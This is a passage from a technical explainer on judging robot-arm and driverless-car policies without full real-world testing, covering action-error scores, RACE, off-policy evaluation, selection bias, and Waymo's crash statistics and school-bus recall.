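Testing in a simulator or a world model still requires running each policy many times. It takes less work to show the policy recorded observations and note the actions it outputs without carrying them out. The same recordings work for every checkpoint, and nobody has to set up a physical scene.

### Validation loss and action error

To score a policy without running it, a developer sets some demonstrations aside before training. *Validation loss* is the training objective computed on these held-out demonstrations. Memorizing the training data doesn't lower it, so a low value shows the policy has learned something that applies to new demonstrations.

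The loss measures different things for different types of policy. ACT predicts a sequence of movements directly, and its loss is the average difference from the demonstrated movements. For a diffusion policy, the training program adds random noise to a demonstrated movement, and the network learns to predict that noise. Its loss is the average error in these predictions over all noise levels, which isn't the same as the error in the movement it finally outputs. The losses of the two policies therefore can't be compared.

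*Action error* compares the movements that each policy outputs with the demonstrated ones. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, defines it as

$$\text{action error} = \frac{1}{NHJ}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left|\hat a_{n,h,j} - a_{n,h,j}\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded frames, $H$ is the number of steps the robot would execute before planning again, and $J$ is the number of joints. The predicted position of a joint is $\hat a$, and the demonstrated position is $a$. Movements further ahead are harder to predict, so a policy with a small $H$ tends to get a lower error.

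Both measures count recoverable errors as heavily as fatal ones. The table-clearing arm can carry a plate three centimetres to the left of the demonstrated path and still get it to the sink, but if it closes its gripper three centimetres to the left of a wine glass, the glass may fall. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using a simulated robot that puts things in a box and closes the lid. In one test, a little noise was added to all of the policy's actions. In another, more noise was added, but only while the robot lined up the lid. The average squared error rose by about 2.5% in both tests, but success fell by 4 points in the first and 40 points in the second.

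Demonstrations also leave out states that only a failing policy reaches. Cowling's study shows that these states can be much more ordinary than a table with a toppled glass.

### A comparison with 930 real rollouts

Cowling trained four types of policy (ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5) to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Each was trained on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations. He scored 82 checkpoints on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 rollouts on a cheap robot arm.

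For each type, a lower action error went with more success. But error and success both improve with more demonstrations, so Cowling also calculated the correlation that would arise if the error reflected nothing except the number of demonstrations:

| Policy | Rank correlation of error with success | Expected from number of demonstrations alone | Among checkpoints with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
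| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed data | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed data | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The first two columns of numbers are nearly the same, so a developer could have predicted success just as well by counting demonstrations. None of the correlations in the last column is distinguishable from zero. Most checkpoints had only ten rollouts, so a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed.

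Action error was misleading for comparing different types of policy. At 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, so policies with lower error generally succeeded less often. Diffusion Policy trained on untrimmed data had the lowest error in the study and succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. With only five policies, an order this close to fully reversed would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Part of the reversal comes from the different values of $H$, which was 24 steps for Diffusion Policy and 100 for ACT.

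The main reason was that the arm often never moved. This happened in 96% of rollouts for the untrimmed Diffusion Policy and 47% for SmolVLA, but never for ACT or π0.5. The demonstrators always moved the arm, so no held-out demonstration shows it at rest throughout. The closest frames are those before the demonstrator's first movement, where the correct action is to hold still, so a policy that never starts moving gets them right.

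Cutting these idle frames from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70 in matched comparisons. The held-out scores got slightly worse, though they were computed on different frames because Cowling trimmed the held-out demonstrations too. A developer who relied on these scores might have rejected the change.

The trials also took place in dimmer light than the demonstrations. In a separate test with brighter light, the untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 rollouts, compared with 2 of 50 for the same checkpoints in dim light. Some of the failures to start therefore happened because conditions had changed, an effect that can't be measured from demonstrations recorded in the original light.

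Action error predicted success better among rollouts in which the arm started. SmolVLA and π0.5 have the same $H$, so their errors are comparable, and at 200 demonstrations the errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11). Their success rates were also close among rollouts that started (71% and 73%), but SmolVLA succeeded in only 38% of all rollouts. Across SmolVLA's checkpoints, the correlation between error and success after starting was −0.81, though this may again largely reflect the number of demonstrations.

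For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, validation loss was misleading even as a measure of training progress. It was lowest at the first saved checkpoint and then rose to two to five times that value, while action error stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended these runs after a tenth of the planned training.

Cowling concludes that action error is useful for deciding when to stop training and for spotting broken runs, but not for choosing between policies. The study covers one task on one arm, so results may differ on other tasks. He also proposes a simple offline test for the failure to start, in which each policy is shown the opening frames of a demonstration to check whether its output would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet compared that test with real rollouts.

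### Open-loop scores in driving

Developers of driving systems can use the same kind of score. In an *open-loop* test, the policy plans a path from recorded sensor data, and the score is the distance between that path and the one the human driver took. The plan doesn't affect the next frame, which also comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, on a road or in a simulator.

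Suppose the position a policy plans for one second ahead is always five centimetres too far to the right. Its open-loop error is five centimetres however long the recording is, because every new frame puts the car back where the human drove. In closed loop, the car could be a metre off course after 20 seconds. The policy might steer back, but the open-loop test doesn't measure this, since the recorded car never strayed from the human's path.

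An open-loop test can also give a good score to a policy that doesn't drive. Cowling compares his motionless robot arms to the *inertia problem* in driving, where a policy learns from its training data that stopped cars usually stay stopped and fails to set off again. If a recording contains 600 frames at a red light, "stay stopped" is correct in 599 of them. A policy that can see its own recent motion may also learn to repeat the driver's last action, which is nearly always close to the next one.

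An open-loop test can also score a policy too low. If the human driver overtook a cyclist and the policy would have waited safely behind, the test counts the difference as an error.

### Counting the errors that matter

One remedy is to ignore the parts of a demonstration where precision doesn't matter. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to mark the decisive stretches of each held-out demonstration, such as grasping or inserting an object. It computes the squared error only in those stretches, after smoothing the policy's output as the robot's controller would and allowing for small differences in timing.

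Across 27 simulated checkpoints, the rank correlation with success was −0.87, compared with −0.61 for the ordinary squared error. For five checkpoints that differed only in the amount of training data, the ordinary error had a correlation of +0.90, so it ranked them in almost reverse order. Cowling found the opposite, with errors that fell as demonstrations were added. The direction of this relationship evidently varies.

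RACE, the method of Kim and colleagues, goes further. It estimates how precise each movement has to be, and it gives less weight to whatever comes after a serious error:

1. The developer collects successful runs that the policy didn't train on. Kim and colleagues used 10 per task in simulation and 30 on real robots.
2. At each recorded moment, the policy predicts its next movements. A program measures how far they are from the recorded ones, separately for quantities such as position and rotation.
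3. The program finds similar moments in the recordings and measures how much the successful movements differed from one another. A chosen quantile of these differences becomes the tolerance $\eta$. It is tight where successful runs agree, as when placing a glass, and loose where they vary, as when crossing open space.
4. A deviation $\delta$ within the tolerance scores 1. A larger one scores $e^{-(\delta/\eta - 1)}$, so a deviation of twice the tolerance scores 0.37. The program combines the scores for position, rotation and so on into one score $p_t$, in which the lowest of them count most.
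5. The program multiplies the scores up to each moment, $C_t = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_t$, and averages $C_t$ over the run and then over all runs.

Suppose a policy scores 0.2 at one moment of a ten-moment run and 1 at the others. A plain average gives 0.92 wherever the error occurs. If the error occurs at the third moment, RACE gives $(2 + 8 \times 0.2)/10 = 0.36$, because the policy would probably never have reached the later recorded states. If it occurs at the ninth, RACE gives 0.84. Penalizing late errors less is also a weakness, since a robot arm that breaks the last glass fails the task just as much as one that breaks the first.

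RACE did distinguish the two kinds of noise in the lid experiment. Its score fell by 1.4% with noise throughout and by 53% with noise at the lid. In 1,800 real rollouts covering six combinations of policy and task, its rankings also agreed with success better than the other scores' rankings did. On the three tasks with a diffusion policy, validation loss ranked the checkpoints roughly in reverse order of success.

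### Shortlisting checkpoints

An offline score doesn't have to find the best checkpoint to be useful. It only has to keep the best one on a shortlist for real testing. Kim and colleagues measured how often this happened in simulation, on eight tasks with ten training runs each. Every run produced 12 checkpoints, and 200 rollouts of each checkpoint determined which was best. Testing a checkpoint with 50 real rollouts, at four minutes each, would give these options:

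| Checkpoints tested | Rollouts | Hours | Best one included, RACE | Best one included, validation loss | Best one included, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 600 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 250 | 17 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 150 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 50 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Shortlisting five checkpoints by RACE saves 350 rollouts but misses the best checkpoint once in 20 runs. Shortlisting three saves another 100 rollouts but misses the best checkpoint once in four runs. Ordinary squared error did worse than random selection, including the best checkpoint in only 8% of shortlists of three and 20% of shortlists of five.

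Missing the best checkpoint may not matter much if the one chosen is nearly as good. On average, the checkpoint with the highest RACE score fell short of the best by 8% of the gap between the best and the worst, compared with 24% for the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. If success rates ranged from 20% to 70%, those shortfalls would be about 4 and 12 percentage points. Even testing all 12 checkpoints wouldn't reliably find the best one, because with 50 rollouts per checkpoint, each success rate has a margin of error of 14 points.

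The rates in the table are uncertain. The 95% interval for RACE with three checkpoints runs from 0.59 to 0.90, and for validation loss from 0.33 to 0.82. The rates also seem to depend on settings tuned to each task. Over all of Kim and colleagues' simulated tests, the average rank correlation was 0.80 with tuned settings and 0.69 with the same settings for every task.

The larger problem for a robot that will work in unfamiliar homes is that nobody measured these rates in new environments. Kim and colleagues did vary the source of the recorded runs, replacing demonstrations with successful runs of another policy, with or without added noise, and RACE still performed well. But the success rates it had to predict came from the ordinary simulated tasks. The checkpoint that performs best in the laboratory may not be the best in a dim kitchen, so a shortlist made from laboratory recordings could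 leave out the best checkpoint for the kitchen.

### Scores meant for a new environment

The most direct way to adapt an offline score to a new environment is to record demonstrations there. Huang and colleagues did this in simulation for three kinds of shift. When objects lay outside the training area, the score based on decisive stretches had a rank correlation of −0.88 with success, compared with −0.77 for ordinary error. For unfamiliar tasks, the correlations were −0.69 and −0.36. For new backgrounds and table textures, the two scores did about equally well (−0.66 and −0.68), but many of the policies almost always failed there, which makes them hard to rank.

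They also tried it on a real arm in unseen environments, with four policies per task. Counting only decisive stretches ranked the policies correctly for pouring water and for arranging a computer mouse. The order was mostly wrong for pulling out a plug, with a correlation of +0.40. The demonstrations for that task came from different operators than the training data, and their style of movement may have distorted the score. A random ordering of four policies would be correct once in 24 tries. The policies also differed in how many objects and environments they had trained on, so counting those might have ranked them just as well.

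Träuble and colleagues avoided demonstrations by using the proxy task described earlier, in which a small network predicts properties such as the cube's position from an encoder's output. They trained 240 encoders and 11,520 policies to find out which measurements predict generalization. Reward in training predicted reward with cube colours from the encoder's training data, but not with colours new to the encoder. The small network's accuracy did predict reward with new colours, provided the researchers measured it on images with a similar shift.

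Träuble and colleagues also ran 960 policies, built on 96 encoders, on the real robot. Policies whose encoders had scored well on labelled real images tended to do better. A developer could choose an encoder for the table-clearing arm the same way, using a few labelled photographs from homes. This would not help them choose between policies that share an encoder, since those policies would all get the same score.

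A third approach measures how much the new environment differs from what the policy encountered in training. Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021) used it in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* to rank 60 policies trained in simulation to grasp a cube. For each policy, they recorded the activity of one network layer during training scenes and fitted a probability distribution to it. They then fed the policy 100 real images and calculated how probable the resulting activity was under that distribution. A low probability indicated that the real images were unlike the training scenes.

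On its own, this ranking was inaccurate and depended heavily on the details of the fit. A policy can have a high familiarity score and still be bad at grasping. Leibovich and colleagues therefore scaled the familiarity score and the policy's success in simulation to between 0 and 1, then multiplied them. Over 225 combinations of settings, the product ranked policies better than simulation alone in 87% of cases. The average gain was 53% when the simulated test used a single fixed appearance, but only 5% when it varied textures, lights and cameras widely.

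Their real trials took about 130 robot hours because they tested every policy twice. The success rates from the two rounds had a rank correlation of 0.97. Few studies repeat their trials, but doing so is useful because no score can be expected to agree with a set of trials better than a repeat of those trials does.

### Predictive red-teaming

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs need images from the new environment. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, generated the images instead, so that they could ask what would happen under a change that nobody had set up. Their method works as follows:

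1. The tester describes a change in words, such as "add a person close to the table".
2. An image editor applies it to about 100 ordinary images from the start of a rollout. A vision-language model picks the best of four attempts at each edit, or discards them all.
3. The policy's network processes each edited image. A program measures how far the resulting internal representation is from the nearest ones for ordinary training images.
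4. The program counts an image as anomalous if this distance exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold so that the share of anomalies among ordinary images equals the policy's known failure rate.
5. The predicted success rate under the change is one minus the share of anomalies among the edited images.

For a policy that succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold would mark 35% of ordinary images as anomalous. If the same threshold marks 90% of the images with a raised table, the predicted success rate is 10%.

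Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions for two grasping policies with more than 500 real rollouts under twelve changes to lighting, table colour, nearby objects and people, and table height. The rank correlation between predicted and real success was 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second, and the average errors were 10 and 19 percentage points. They consider 19 points roughly within the noise of about 20 rollouts per condition, but chance alone would produce an average error of at most about 9 points. The predictions for the first policy were therefore about as accurate as the trials could show, but those for the second were clearly off.

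Some of the effects would have been hard to guess. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference. The method correctly predicted that the height change would be worse. The team collected about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions it predicted would be worst. After further training, success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

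The method can find only changes visible to a camera, so it would miss a heavier plate that looks the same as a light one. It also uses only the first image of a rollout, and the editor doesn't change shadows when it changes the lighting.

More fundamentally, it assumes that unfamiliar scenes lead to failure at a fixed rate, but a brightly patterned tablecloth may look unfamiliar without making plates any harder to grasp. In CoinRun, the score would probably miss failures. If the agent's internal features don't represent the coin, as Trinh and colleagues suspect, a detector built on those features would not flag a coin in the wrong place. This kind of score therefore predicts a loss of skill better than it reveals a wrong goal.

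### Records made by another policy

Predictive red-teaming uses a policy's results in familiar conditions to predict its results in new ones. *Off-policy evaluation* uses one policy's recorded results to estimate how well a different policy would do in the same environment. The recordings must contain outcomes, including failures, not just demonstrations.

The classic method is *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to recorded rollouts that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. Suppose an old version of the arm picked up wine glasses by the stem on 200 tables and by the bowl on 800. It succeeded on 180 of the stem tables and 400 of the bowl tables, or 58% overall. A new version will use the stem 80% of the time instead of 20%. Each stem rollout therefore gets a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$ and each bowl rollout $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. The estimate for the new version is

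$$\frac{180 \times 4 + 400 \times 0.25}{1{,}000} = 82\%$$

This is what the new version would achieve if each grip's success rate stayed the same. If the old arm had never gripped the stem, the recordings would contain only bowl grips, each with a weight of 0.2, and the same formula would give 10% because it would leave out the 80% of cases in which the new version grips the stem.

This is why off-policy evaluation needs *overlap*, which *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) defines as a requirement that the old policy sometimes take each action that the new one may take. In tasks with several steps, the old policy must also reach every state that the new one reaches. Even then, a limited set of recordings may miss some of these cases, as *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out. However, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*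 (2026) notes that the recordings need to cover only what the tested policy would do, which is less than a developer would need to find the best possible policy.

Longer tasks make overlap much harder to achieve, because the weight of a rollout is the product of the ratios at every step:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

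$G_i$ is the outcome of recorded rollout $i$, and each $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the new policy takes some action 90% of the time and the old one takes it 10% of the time, a rollout with ten such actions has a weight of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. The old policy would produce that rollout once in ten billion tries, so the recordings almost certainly don't contain it. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared this case with a 100-step task that had the same maximum weight but a much smaller difference between the policies at each step. The large difference over ten steps caused bigger errors.

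An evaluator can check for this problem by computing the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of rollout $i$. If one of 1,000 rollouts has a weight of 500 and the others have weights of 0.5, the effective sample size is about four.

Importance sampling suits robots badly for another reason. Many robot policies always choose the same action in a given state, and with continuous movements the old policy will practically never have chosen exactly that one. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, therefore asked a simpler question about each action. They call it *feasible* if a perfect policy could still succeed afterwards, and *catastrophic* if not. Let $\epsilon$ be the average chance per step that the policy takes its first catastrophic action, and $c$ the largest chance that bad luck ruins a feasible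 one. Over $T$ steps, the success rate is at least

$$1 - T(\epsilon + c)$$

With 50 steps and no bad luck, the formula guarantees that the policy succeeds at least 90% of the time when $\epsilon$ is 0.2%, but it guarantees nothing when $\epsilon$ is 2%.

Recordings only partly show which actions were feasible. Every action in a successful rollout must have been feasible, but a failed rollout doesn't show which action caused the failure. The method applies to policies that choose actions by estimating their chance of success. It checks whether those estimates are higher for actions from successful rollouts than for recorded actions in general. *Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan and colleagues, 2019) reports that this score correlated with the real success of 15 grasping models much better than the standard training error did. Leibovich and colleagues later found that their own method ranked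 policies better in every comparison, even though they gave Irpan and colleagues' method recordings of the policies it had to rank.

The classification method still needs broad data. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge making the strong assumption that a policy's errors on the recorded actions reflect the errors it makes when acting on its own. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) tested this kind of dependence on data for methods that choose among off-policy estimators. The experiment mixed data from the tested policy with data from a very different one, and most of the methods got worse as the tested policy's share fell to zero.

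Scoring a policy for an unfamiliar home also requires recordings from that home or others like it. A thousand rollouts recorded in a laboratory can show how a new policy would do there, but not necessarily in a home. Irpan and colleagues could judge how simulation-trained policies would do in the real world because older robots had already collected data there.

### What repeated selection does to a score

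The best of several equally good checkpoints looks better than it is, as the calculation for 20 checkpoints showed earlier. Checkpoints usually differ somewhat, so suppose that the true rates of the 20 vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 50 rollouts each, the standard error is about 7 points. The share of the variation in observed rates that reflects real differences is then

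$$\frac{5^2}{5^2 + 7.1^2} \approx \frac{1}{3}$$

The best observed rate will be around 66%, which is 16 points above average. Only a third of that lead is real, so the chosen checkpoint's true rate will be about 55%.

Shortlisting checkpoints with an offline score reduces this inflation because fewer checkpoints compete on rollouts. If the checkpoints are equally good and each gets 50 rollouts, the winner's measured success rate will be too high by an average of about 11 or 12 percentage points with 12 candidates and about 6 with three. The winner's offline score will be inflated instead, but this is harmless if nobody uses it as a forecast.

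The same bias affects off-policy evaluation. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) notes that a policy fitted to a set of records will look too good when the developer evaluates it on those records.

As with simulators, selecting policies by a score favours those that exploit a flaw in it. In Cowling's study, ranking policies by action error would have put first the one that hardly ever moved the robot, and using more held-out demonstrations would not have changed that.

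Tests in new environments have the same problem when developers use them repeatedly. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the table-clearing arm in the same 30 homes and keeps the one that scores best. Assume the versions are equally good over all homes, but each has its own strengths and weaknesses, so its success rate in a given home varies around the typical rate there with a standard deviation of 20 points. Each version's average over 30 homes will then have a standard error of about $20/\sqrt{30} = 3.7$ points, and the top scorer will look about 7 points better than it is, even with unlimited rollouts in those homes.

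The team will probably also study the failures, collect demonstrations of whatever went wrong and test again in the same homes. This is a sensible way to improve the arm. But after a few rounds, the developers have fitted the arm to those 30 homes through their own decisions, even if no image from them ever entered the training data. The homes have become development data, and a high success rate there is no longer evidence about unfamiliar ones. Checking for overlap between training and test data, as Cowling's scoring program does automatically, would not catch this. (Test tasks can also leak into training data outright, which is a particular problem for language models.)

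The usual protection is to divide the homes into two groups before testing starts. The team can use the first group as often as it likes to compare versions and look for failures. It tests only the final version in the second group, once, and reports that result. If the team changes the arm because of that result, the second group's homes join the first, and the next version needs new homes for its final test.

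## Driverless cars: evidence from deployment in new places

The Toyota team's 1,800 real rollouts were a large evaluation by robotics standards. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, makes more than 500,000 paid trips a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), and every trip takes place where the policy has to work. But the worst failures on the road are so rare that even months of driving may include none.

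### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Their human benchmark, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* summarises it, was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has no deaths at all, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives the distance that rules out a higher rate with 95% confidence:

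$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover about 275 million miles. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before the cars went on sale.

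A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are a fifth safer than human drivers, rather than no worse, would take more than ten billion miles by the usual sample-size formula, because the two death rates are so close.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. At its stated pace of over four million miles a week, Waymo would have passed 275 million in early July. Most of those miles came from carrying passengers rather than from testing before release, so they don't refute Kalra and Paddock.

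It doesn't complete their proof either. Waymo publishes no separate figure for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. The human figure of 1.09 also includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, in a message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), points out that the calculation also assumes that the system and its use stay the same throughout.

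### What the crash records show

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. Waymo's analysis works like this:

1. It counts the crashes that operators have to report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.
2. It calculates a human crash rate from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties.
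3. It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because about 32% of them never reach the police.
4. It weights the human rate in each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, much like the earlier reweighting of tables with wine glasses.

Over the 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The comparison includes crashes that were the other driver's fault. The last two columns below follow from the published rates:

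| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human | Serious crashes expected at human rate | Serious crashes, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 9 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 32 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 2 | 0 |

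Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but a fleet with the human crash rate would also have had none there about 15% of the time. The overall result for injuries is much better supported. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%.

Waymo did this analysis itself, although it has published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and the data are open. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides an outside check. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US car insurers. IIHS researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, and judged which of the remaining 736 a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% met that standard, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars.

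Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Allowing for chance, the 68% reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. If the researchers had judged twice as many of Waymo's crashes to be reportable, the reduction would still be 37%. They found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

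Both analyses depend on mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other companies have to report crashes but not miles, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for them.

### A city or season outside the record

IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had only just started and the sample was small. Waymo later reported 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The early Austin result was probably mostly noise, but nobody could have known that from the first months of driving.

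The number of cities in Waymo's record (five) matters more than the number of miles for predicting its crash rate in a new city, just as new homes mattered more than repeated rollouts. If a sixth city were a random draw from the same population, the spread among the five would give a 95% prediction range of 7% to 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (calculated on the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates).

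Most of that spread comes from the human drivers, whose injury crash rate varies more than threefold between the five areas. Waymo's varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles. The same kind of calculation predicts a rate between 0.2 and 1.1 for Waymo in a sixth city. Waymo's crash rate therefore seems to carry over from place to place better than its advantage over human drivers does.

Waymo acknowledges that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own figures nor the human ones cover driving in snow. Driving another hundred million miles in Phoenix wouldn't change that. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo also can't adjust its comparison for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

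The safety benefit also depends on the mix of driving situations. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A city with few intersections and a lot of stop-and-go traffic might see a smaller benefit, even if the policy behaved as it does elsewhere.

### Opening a city in stages

Operators generally enter a new city in stages. People first drive the cars by hand to map the streets. The software then drives with a trained person ready to take over. Later it drives without that person, at first carrying only employees and finally the public. Each stage is an out-of-distribution test with more at stake than the one before.

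Mapping a city before testing starts gives the policy the positions of lanes and traffic lights, but it still has to handle unfamiliar local driving habits and weather.

In the supervised stage, the trained person prevents many of the failures that the test is supposed to count. According to an older VentureBeat article, Waymo has dealt with this by simulating what would have happened if the person hadn't taken over. Engineers look for collisions and near misses in the simulation and add the case to a library of scenarios for testing later software. The simulation uses real behaviour up to the takeover but predicts everything after it.

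Driverless miles provide direct evidence of safety, but rarer outcomes take more miles to test. People average 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so about 800,000 driverless miles without one would show that the cars are no worse than people. A fleet as good as Waymo's average would still have a 41% chance of at least one injury crash over that distance, so it would often need to drive further. Showing the same for serious crashes would take about 14 million miles without one. The Atlanta service had not driven that far by June 2026, long after it opened to the public.

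The decision to open service in a new place therefore has to be based on other evidence. Waymo (2020) noted that there was no universally accepted way to evaluate the safety of autonomous vehicles, and described its own framework as a set of complementary methods. The company says it checks every new combination of software and hardware against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and the surrounding operations. Crash data collected after opening are then used to check that process.

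Residents of a new city may wait a long time for local crash figures. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo operated in 15 US cities in September 2026, but the crash analysis covered five metropolitan areas. Atlanta first appeared in the analysis that Waymo (2026) published in June.

The vehicles change as well. In October, Waymo (2026) announced that a new version of its Ojai vehicle would start in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas before going to other cities. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, an evaluator can compare the new vehicle's performance with Waymo's long local record. Waymo had only recently opened in Las Vegas, so if the new vehicle does badly there, it will be harder to tell whether the vehicle or the city is the cause.

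### Driving past stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop arm to let children on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The software had long included features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and a release dated 20 August changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as being in the way and made it drive on.

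Waymo installed the software release across most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation on 17 October, gives media reports as the reason. Waymo corrected the software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and later declared a recall. Waymo knew of twelve related citations and no collisions.

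The failure came from a change to the policy, not from the new place. The buses were the same in August as in September, but after the change the policy failed in a situation that it had apparently handled better before. The millions of miles driven before the release were therefore the wrong evidence for judging the changed policy.

Staged bus stops on a closed road might have revealed the fault earlier. The number needed depends on the share of bus stops at which the cars moved off, which the recall report doesn't include. If that share was 5%, about 60 staged stops would have had a 95% chance of showing the fault at least once, and at five minutes each they would have taken five hours. If it was 1%, the same chance would have required 300 stops and 25 hours. Either test would have cost much less than a recall, although an operator would have to repeat it for every release and for many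 other situations. Simulation would reduce the cost further if it reproduced the bus's movements well enough to trigger the faulty prediction.

Whether a test detected the fault would have depended on when each run ended. A test that counted a success as soon as the car stopped would have passed the faulty software every time.

After Waymo said it had updated the software, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November of its cars illegally passing school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In January 2026, a car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The NTSB (National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator) found that the assistant, who was in Michigan, wrongly answered "No". The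 car then drove on and was one of six vehicles that passed the bus while it was stopped.

Testing the software alone would not have revealed that failure, because the software sent the right question to the operator's assistants. The operator would also have had to test the assistants, for example by showing them recorded scenes and counting their mistakes. Such a test needs no cars or closed roads, so it would probably have cost even less than the staged stops.

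NHTSA opened another inquiry in November 2026 to find out whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The period since March includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

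None of the incidents in the recall caused a collision, so they don't appear in the crash comparison. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in remarks reported by Infobae that aggregate safety figures can understate unusual cases of this kind. The record of fewer injuries is still good evidence about injuries, but it doesn't measure whether the cars obey the law around school buses.

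### Making rare dangers common

An evaluator who creates dangerous situations on purpose needs far fewer miles. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close once every 10,000 miles, and the policy crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. It then crashes once per million miles on average. Estimating that rate with a standard error of about 10% of its value requires about 100 crashes, which would take 100 million miles of ordinary simulated driving. If every simulated mile contains a cut-in, it would take 10,000 miles.

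The evaluator then has to correct for having made cut-ins 10,000 times too common. This is importance sampling again, applied to environments instead of recorded actions:

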